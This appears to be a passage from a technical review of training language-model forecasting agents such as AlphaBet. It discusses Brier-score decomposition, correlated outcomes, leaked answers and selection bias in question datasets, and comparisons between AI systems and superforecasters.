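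About 60% of the improvement on Forecast-Dojo came from training on one date per event, and using several dates added the rest. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Some of this gain may be due to repetition in the one-date agent's training, because it had the same number of updates per training step as the several-date agent and so went through its tasks almost four times as often. A version of AlphaBet that carried notes from one date to the next did slightly worse than the version without notes.

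### Finding evidence and reporting probabilities

An agent's forecast can be off because it missed relevant articles or because it drew the wrong probability from those it read. Ye and colleagues prove that, under a proper score, the expected loss splits into these two parts. Suppose an agent's articles support a probability of 0.7 for each of many events, while the full archive would support 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. If the agent states 0.8, its average squared distance from the archive's probabilities is (0.1² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.05. The missing articles account for 0.04 of this, and stating 0.8 instead of 0.7 accounts for 0.01. The first part is a grouping loss, as in the example that mixes blunders with differences in tone.

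To measure both parts, the researchers saved the articles that the agent had found before and after training. They then gave each set to the untrained and the trained model, neither of which could search. These are the Brier scores:

| Model that makes the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
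| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Roughly four fifths of the gain came from using the same articles better, which improved the score by about 0.06. Finding better articles improved it by 0.014 to 0.016. Models from two other companies also forecast slightly better with the articles the agent found after training, so the benefit of its improved searches wasn't limited to its own forecasts.

More than half of the reporting gain appeared even without articles. In that condition, the untrained model scored worse than equal probabilities would (0.801 against 0.771), and the trained model scored about the same as equal probabilities. Much of what the model learned was therefore probably to stop stating unjustified probabilities.

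Ye and colleagues also retrained GLM-4.5-Air with their own version of the OpenForecaster method. This improved its Brier score on FutureX to 0.583 but worsened it on Forecast-Dojo to 0.765. They suggest that training on fixed articles taught the model to search less, and its tool calls per forecast fell from 12.4 to 8.3. The scoring also put the model at a disadvantage, because it stated a probability for only one answer and the researchers divided the rest equally among the other options. With eight options, if the model gives its top answer 0.5, each of the others gets about 0.07, even a strong second candidate.

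### Outcomes that depend on each other

The 3,965 training tasks share outcomes in groups of about four, so their labels are not independent. If forecast errors for the same event have a correlation of 0.5, the tasks provide as much information about an average as roughly 1,600 independent tasks would. At a correlation of 0.9, the equivalent is about 1,100, only slightly more than the number of events.

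One outcome can validly be used to score forecasts made on several dates. A proper score rewards the right probability on each date, and the expected total is the sum of the expected scores whether or not the dates are independent. Dependence between dates affects the margins of error, so Ye and colleagues resample whole events, with all their dates, when they calculate confidence intervals.

Different events can also share a cause. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a party a 70% chance in each of 100 local races. If the races were independent, the party would usually win between 61 and 79 of them. If a national swing gives every pair of results a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the share won rises from 0.046 to 0.151, and the party could plausibly win only 45. Increasing the number of races to 1,000 only lowers the standard deviation to 0.146. A model trained on that election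 would learn the swing as if it were a general fact about such races.

Collecting questions from many topics and years reduces this problem, and confidence intervals should be computed by resampling groups of related events. Turtel and colleagues treat their 1,265 questions as independent when computing intervals for their Brier scores, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

### Leaked answers and selected questions

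A researcher who tests a model on past events has to keep later information out of its input. Search engines can leak this information because publishers update old articles and later events influence the ranking of results. If a leak gave a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 the answers to 5% of the questions, its score would fall to 0.19, an improvement about as large as the trained model's lead over o1.

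Turtel and colleagues tested only on dates after the last training question had resolved and used another model to find and remove questions with suspicious headlines. Ye and colleagues used a dated archive and trained on events that occurred after the release of GLM-4.5-Air, so the original model couldn't have memorized the outcomes.

A question can contain its own answer. Chandak and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions to avoid this, but still found the exact answer in the text of more than 40% of the questions they had selected. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their forecaster worse, presumably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Rewriting or removing the questions that leaked their answers reversed this effect. Training on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

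News articles can also report events late. An article from July may cover something that happened in May, so even articles published a month earlier could reveal the outcome. Chandak and colleagues searched for the earliest date on which the answer to each test question was known, but doing the same for the training set was too expensive.

The way questions are selected can distort the rates even when no answers leak. Suppose 100 questions each ask about an event with a 30% chance of happening before December. If 15 of the events have happened by June, a dataset of questions resolved by then contains 15 yeses and no noes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. Questions written from news articles have a similar bias, because asking who will become prime minister by 17 July assumes that somebody will. A model can learn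 from these questions who is likely to be chosen, but not how often such decisions are postponed.

Finally, the frequency of an event changes over time. If a central bank cuts interest rates at 70% of its meetings during a downturn and 10% afterwards, a model that still predicts 0.7 after the downturn has an expected Brier score 0.36 higher than one that predicts 0.1. AlphaBet's test began right after its training period and lasted three months, so its results can't show how quickly such training becomes outdated.

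### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) were still ahead on the benchmark ForecastBench in October 2025. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

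Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters received the market price on questions from prediction markets, and that 442 of the 527 entries scored worse than that price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Parity on these questions may therefore partly reflect how well a system uses the price.

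In Metaculus's tournaments, people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of training on outcomes, because the leading system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a process for searching and filtering news. The controlled experiments by Turtel, Chandak, Ye and their colleagues are better evidence that the training itself helps.

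*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as an open problem. These are even harder to learn from than forecasts of ordinary events, because a conditional forecast has no outcome if its condition never comes true.

### From events to human judgments

The same training methods apply whether y is an election result or a rater's vote: a proper reward without division by the standard deviation, a single pass through the data, and a test on later or unrelated items. Most of AlphaBet's improvement came from reporting better probabilities, which a model of human preferences also has to do. AlphaBet also searched for information better, but this matters less for predicting human judgments, since the model can usually see the same request and answers as the judge.

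Dependence between labels is usually easier to handle when the labels are human judgments than when they are outcomes of one-time events. A developer can recruit separate judges for separate items and limit how many judgments each person gives, but can't prevent the economy from affecting a hundred elections. People's tastes also change, but the developer can measure this by asking about the same items again.

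One-time events differ from sampled judgments mainly in how predictions can be checked. If a model predicts that 70% of people prefer answer B, a developer can ask 50 people and estimate the rate to within about 0.13. That rate is a property of the population and the item, even if the model missed something the judges noticed. A one-time event has no such rate. Two forecasters with different information can both be calibrated while one gives an event a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.9, and the outcome can't show that either was wrong.

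Researchers can still check whether forecasts of unresolved events are consistent with each other. For example, the probability that something happens by June can't exceed the probability that it happens by December. Chandak and colleagues applied such checks to questions about events up to 2028, and training improved their model's consistency by 44% on one type of measure and 19% on another. Consistency is a much weaker test than an audit set, because a model that predicts 0.5 for both June and December passes whatever the true probabilities are.
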